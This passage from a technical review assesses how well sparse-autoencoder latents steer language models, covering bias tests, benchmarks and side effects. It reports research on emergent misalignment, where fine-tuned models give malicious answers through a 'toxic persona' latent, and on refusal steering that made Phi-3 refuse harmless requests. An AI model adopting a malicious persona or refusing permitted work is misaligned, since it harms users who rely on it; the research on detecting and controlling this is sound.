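| A latent specific to immigration | Answers opposing immigration | Up 3.9% |

The two political latents changed answers about abortion in the direction their labels suggest. The latent for awareness of gender bias is harder to interpret, because one might expect more awareness of bias to make the model less biased. Anthropic's researchers point out that the automated labels describe only the subject of the texts that activate a latent, not whether raising it will make the model more or less biased.

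The effects on other subjects are a more serious problem for precise control. The pro-life latent did not seem to be active on texts about immigration, but steering with it changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as steering with the immigration latent did. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in political writing, so the pro-life latent's direction may represent a broader conservative position. Its label would then be too narrow, because the direction would also cover immigration.

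Some of the unexpected changes could also be noise. The researchers tested 29 latents on nine categories of social bias, which gives 261 combinations where a change could appear by chance, and they estimated the model's answer to each question from only ten samples. They also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some changes may reflect a difference in how it interpreted the question.

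The latents for neutrality and for multiple perspectives gave the most encouraging results, and both tended to lower bias in all nine categories. The neutrality latent slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test, while the multiple-perspectives latent left it unchanged. However, raising the multiple-perspectives latent to a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%.

In a preliminary comparison, the researchers found that rewording the prompt to change the model's political answers had about as many effects on unrelated subjects as steering did. These side effects may therefore come partly from how the model connects political opinions, so a better dictionary would not necessarily remove them.

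### Labels that hold only at some strengths

Researchers usually check a label by steering with one latent at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength, steered with several latents together, and compared the results with those from steering along random directions. They used a TopK dictionary for Qwen3 1.7B, a JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary from the company Goodfire for Llama 3.1 8B.

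One Qwen latent was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on disclaimers in which the model describes itself as an AI. Without steering, Qwen gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Steering strongly *towards* the latent reduced this to zero. At half that strength, Qwen dropped the disclaimer and answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent.

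A similar latent in Gemma gave a cleaner result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered away from it, the model stopped giving disclaimers and began to write as "we". The latent's label predicts the loss of the disclaimers but not the switch to "we".

These results show that a successful test at one strength can't establish what a direction does at others. They don't show that either label is wrong at the values the latent takes in ordinary text. The change in Qwen's voice appeared when the added vector was about a third as long as the average activation, which is a large disturbance. It is unclear how common such changes of voice are. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent examples, and the text had usually deteriorated by the time steering changed the style of the replies.

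Three of the Qwen latents had labels with no obvious connection to practical instructions: philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When the researchers suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the instructions stayed grammatical, but placeholder text replaced much of the content.

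To check whether any equally large disturbance would produce placeholder text, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added random vectors that changed the length and direction of the activations as much as suppressing the three latents did. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the latents suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random vectors. The damage therefore depended on the latents' directions. But few replies were affected, and they came from only six prompts.

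The study also casts doubt on how other researchers measure the quality of steered text. Programs that check for repeated phrases and abnormal lengths found no failures in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of its usual level. A steering experiment that relies on such programs can therefore count badly damaged text as a success.

### Association and effect

Researchers can find a latent for steering by its label, or they can run the model on many prompts and look for latents whose activity rises and falls with the behaviour of interest. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether this kind of association predicts the result of steering in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

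They used eleven tasks with known answers, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and measured $F$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$, they calculated how strongly the activation $\mathbf{x}$ points along that direction, $s = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. They then fitted a straight line relating $F$ to $s$ across prompts that had the same answer and the same length. The slope of the line,

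$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, F)}{\mathrm{var}(s)},$$

gives the change in $F$ that someone would expect from moving the activation one unit along $\mathbf{d}$. To measure the real change, the researchers steered a small distance $\varepsilon$ in each direction and calculated

$$T = \frac{F(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\mathbf{d}) - F(\mathbf{x} - \varepsilon\mathbf{d})}{2\varepsilon},$$

averaged over the prompts.

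The slope and the measured effect can differ because activations vary in many directions at once. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the model's output equals the second. A line fitted to the output against the first entry has a slope of 1, even though changing the first entry alone has no effect on the output. Latents that are usually active together create the same problem on a larger scale.

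For each task, Guo and colleagues chose the ten latents with the largest slopes. The typical slope was about 130 times the measured effect in GPT-2 and about 400 times in Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in between. For latents chosen by a more elaborate statistical method, the slopes were still roughly 20 to 35 times the effect predicted from the model's gradients. The problem isn't specific to one type of autoencoder, since the GPT-2 dictionary was ReLU, the two Gemma dictionaries were JumpReLU and the Llama dictionary was TopK.

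The slope also had the wrong sign in 50% of cases for GPT-2, 43% for Gemma 2 2B, 21% for Gemma 2 9B and 40% for Llama. In these cases, steering towards the latent changed the probability of the right answer in the opposite direction to the one predicted from the association. These percentages overstate the evidence, because noise in the slopes alone would produce many wrong signs. The researchers therefore separately checked the 80 cases where both the slope and the predicted effect were clearly different from zero. The signs disagreed in 22, which is still too many to rely on associations when choosing which way to steer.

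Attribution predicted the effects better. This is the gradient-based estimate that Templeton and colleagues had used to find the important latents in Sonnet's answer about Kobe Bryant. For small steering steps, it predicted the sign of the effect correctly in all 380 cases and the size almost exactly. It also predicted the sign of 91 to 97% of the nonzero effects of ablating single latents, compared with only 17 to 35% for the slopes.

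Attribution became less accurate as the steering steps grew. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's highest activation, the attribution estimate was wrong by more than half its size for 65 to 74% of the latents chosen by the statistical method. Many steering demonstrations use changes of about this size, at which steering with a latent is the only reliable way to learn its effect.

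The experiments don't directly test written labels, because the researchers ranked latents by their statistical association with an answer. But they do show why a label based on activating texts can fail in the same way. Statistical associations and activating texts both come from observing the model without intervening, so neither shows what happens when one latent changes without the others that normally accompany it.

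### A benchmark against simpler methods

Even a latent with the right effect has limited practical use if a simpler method works better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with a range of alternatives on the same concepts in *AxBench*. They used JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope for two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the written labels of the dictionary's latents.

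The alternatives to steering with the labelled latent included:

- **Prompting**, in which a written instruction tells the model to include the concept.
- **Fine-tuning**, in which further training on examples changes the model's weights. This included LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights.
- **Difference-in-means**, which steers with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, as Templeton and colleagues had also tried on Sonnet.
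- **ReFT-r1**, a new method of the researchers' own, which learns a single direction that both detects the concept and steers towards it.

The methods that needed training data used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. A language model wrote the examples that contained it, for less than $0.00006 each. Having this many examples removes much of the disadvantage that simple vectors had on Sonnet, where each came from only a few texts.

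Each steered model then replied to ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice or an explanation. A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it answered the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($q$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{q}}.$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a reply that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0. A fluent story about the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a question about tax would therefore score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the ten instructions for each concept and measured the result on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength would not raise the score.

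Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 was the only method of changing activations that came close to them. Difference-in-means did worse, and the latents did worst. The latents were also worse than ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means at detecting concepts. The detection test included texts that use a word in a different sense from the concept's, so a method that responded only to the word would get them wrong.

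Prompting has an advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions, but it can't replace steering for some uses, such as testing what a direction inside the model does. The comparison with difference-in-means is more informative because both methods add a single vector to the same activations.

AxBench may underestimate how well the dictionaries' directions can steer, even though every concept it tested was the label of a latent. Some labels could be wrong, and a steered latent was still scored on whether it matched its label. The alternatives learned from examples of whatever the label described, so a wrong label didn't put them at the same disadvantage. A low score for a latent may therefore mean that its direction steers badly, or that it steers well towards something the label doesn't describe. Wu and colleagues measured the two failures together, which is the right test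 for someone who picks latents by reading their labels.

### Latents that detect and latents that drive

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) addressed the second possibility in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. For example, one latent might be active whenever the word "San" appears, while another makes "Francisco" more likely to come next. A label based on activating text describes the first latent well but may miss the second latent's effect on the output.

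They gave each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most strongly, according to the matrix that produces the model's token scores. The *input score* measures how often these tokens are also among those that activate the latent. The *output score* measures how much steering with the latent on a neutral prompt raises their probability and rank.

A latent that is active on "cat" and whose direction points towards "cat" would have a high input score. But its output score would be low if later layers did not use this direction or cancelled it, because steering would then not make the model write "cat". The output score needs only a short steering run, so a researcher can discard unsuitable latents before generating long replies.

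Latents rarely scored high on both measures. When Arad and colleagues removed latents with low output scores, steering results improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. This is strong evidence that much of the poor performance in earlier comparisons came from choosing the wrong latents. However, the output score is itself a small steering test, so part of the improvement comes from keeping latents that have already passed one.

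Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users add tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each latent in two JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, they found the tag that best matched the posts on which the latent was often active. A good match required both precision and recall, so a latent active on only a few of the posts about baseball would not get the label "baseball". After removing latents with low output scores, they kept at most 50 latent-tag pairs from each site.

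When the strength was chosen separately for each latent, these latents came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, but not to its result for prompting. The labels also predicted effects surprisingly well when the researchers left out the output score and matched latents to tags by activity alone. Activity can therefore be a useful guide to a latent's effect when the label fits it well in both respects.

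The result does not overturn AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs that matched best, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the full list of labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's study shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but it may have none for the particular concept someone needs. The method also requires thousands of tagged posts, so it loses one of the main attractions of an autoencoder, which is learning without labelled data.

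A latent can even steer towards a feature that never activates it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this with L1 and TopK autoencoders trained on a toy model with known features. The toy model stored some features in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (−1, 0), and the dictionary has one latent, along (1, 0). When B is present, the latent's reading is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so ablating the latent has no effect. But when neither feature is present, subtracting the latent's direction from the activation makes B appear.

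Bal found five such pairs. In each, steering the latent affected one member 143 to 310 times as much as other features, even though the latent was never active for that member. Even in a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features that seemed to have a matching latent failed the ablation test. Only seven of the 83 concepts he tried in a public GPT-2 dictionary had a matching latent, and one of those seven also failed. That sample is too small to estimate a rate for real models, but the toy example shows why successful steering, especially with a negative strength, is poor evidence that a latent would work as a monitor.

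### Side effects and consistency

How useful a steering direction is also depends on whether it has the same effect in different texts and how much else it changes. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured both for 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's direction to the last token's activation in a range of texts, including some where the latent was normally inactive.

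If $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_k$ is the change in all the token scores for text $k$ and $\bar{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}$ is the average change over $n$ texts, the latent's stability is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_k,\, \bar{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\right)\right|.$$

A latent that always changes token scores along the same line has a stability of 1. Duan measured side effects by counting the latents in a later layer that changed noticeably and dividing that count by the size of the change in token scores.

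He then tried to predict both measures without steering, from properties such as how closely the latent's direction resembles those of its neighbours and which tokens it promotes directly. Steering towards a latent whose direction overlaps with many others should disturb more latents. For each model, he picked a group of latents predicted to steer cleanly and a group predicted not to, and tested both on new texts.

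| Model | Autoencoder | Stability: clean group | Stability: other group | Side effects: clean group | Side effects: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions worked for both stability and side effects in GPT-2. In Pythia only the difference in stability was statistically significant, and in Gemma and Llama only the difference in side effects was. The most predictive property also varied from model to model, so a researcher would have to repeat the work for each new dictionary.

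The low stability in the two larger models matters more than the modest gains from screening. Even latents in the clean groups changed the token scores in very different ways from one text to another. This instability can't be attributed to the type of autoencoder, because Duan did not test different types on the same model. He also steered with quite small vectors, and a large clamp might have more uniform effects, since a large enough vector dominates the activation in every text.

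Hoang and colleagues found by ablation in Gemma 2 2B that few latents have one consistent effect. They selected latents for their role in the model's knowledge of which country a city is in. Only 5 of 7,715 had such an effect in a ReLU autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK autoencoder, and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka autoencoder. They looked only at latents active in at least eight texts, and their test for a single direction was strict, so a latent that failed it could still have similar effects in similar texts.

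A latent can be useful without having a fixed effect on the output. For example, a latent that helps the model copy words from the prompt has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. On a task that required the model to apply labels defined in the prompt, ablating nine such TopK latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at about 94% on average. Adding a fixed vector is a poor way to control a process like this, because the right output depends on the prompt.

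Steering can also make a model worse at tasks with no obvious connection to the latent. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests. The model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. A developer would therefore need to test the steered model as thoroughly as a newly trained one.

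Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used the dictionary differently to limit side effects. They measured which latents became more active in text that a model wrote under various steering vectors. They then learned a linear relationship between a vector and its effects, and used it to construct a vector that would activate a chosen latent while affecting others as little as possible. Their method uses latents to measure the effects of steering, and the vector it adds need not be any latent's decoder direction. It therefore does not assume that the best way to produce text about a concept is to add the direction that reconstructs it.

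### A latent for a toxic persona

The strongest case for steering with latents comes from research on emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to investigate this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

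"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared the activity of latents in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, then steered with latents that had become more active to see which of them controlled the fine-tuned models' malicious behaviour. The most important was a "toxic persona" latent, which was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards this latent produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it made such answers less common.

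This is more convincing than the earlier demonstrations, partly because the researchers had a specific behaviour to explain and steering changed it in both directions. The latent's activations without steering also helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. The explanation also makes sense of why training on code should affect unrelated answers, since a model that has learned to write in the voice of a malicious character will use that voice for other subjects too.

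The researchers found several related latents, so the result doesn't show that the toxic persona is a single unit of the model. It also doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary for control. The average difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning might steer it just as well, although that vector would not come with examples of text to suggest what it meant. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour. The latent was mainly useful for suggesting an explanation for the misalignment, which the researchers could then test.

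### What separates the successes from the failures

Steering performance depends most on how researchers choose the latents. AxBench chose latents by their labels, and they performed poorly. Arad and colleagues checked each latent's effect on the output before using it, and the OpenAI team steered with many candidates before settling on the most important. For small changes, attribution can estimate these effects from the model's gradients. With these methods, researchers measure or estimate a latent's effect on the output and use its label to help explain that effect.

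A fixed vector has a reasonable chance of producing a persona, a political position or a tone, because each can affect almost any sentence in roughly the same way. It is less likely to make a model copy a word or apply a rule from the prompt, since these tasks require a different output each time. Steering is also more likely to succeed when the researcher can choose the concept after seeing which latents work. A developer who has to control one particular behaviour can't do this, and for most such tasks a prompt or fine-tuning is likely to work better.

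It is less certain how much of this applies to L1 autoencoders. The only large-model test of L1 autoencoders described here used 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's researchers chose because of their subject matter. AxBench and the replies to it used JumpReLU dictionaries. Guo and colleagues found a gap between what latents are associated with and what effect they have in every type of autoencoder they tested, and there is no obvious reason why an L1 penalty would close it.
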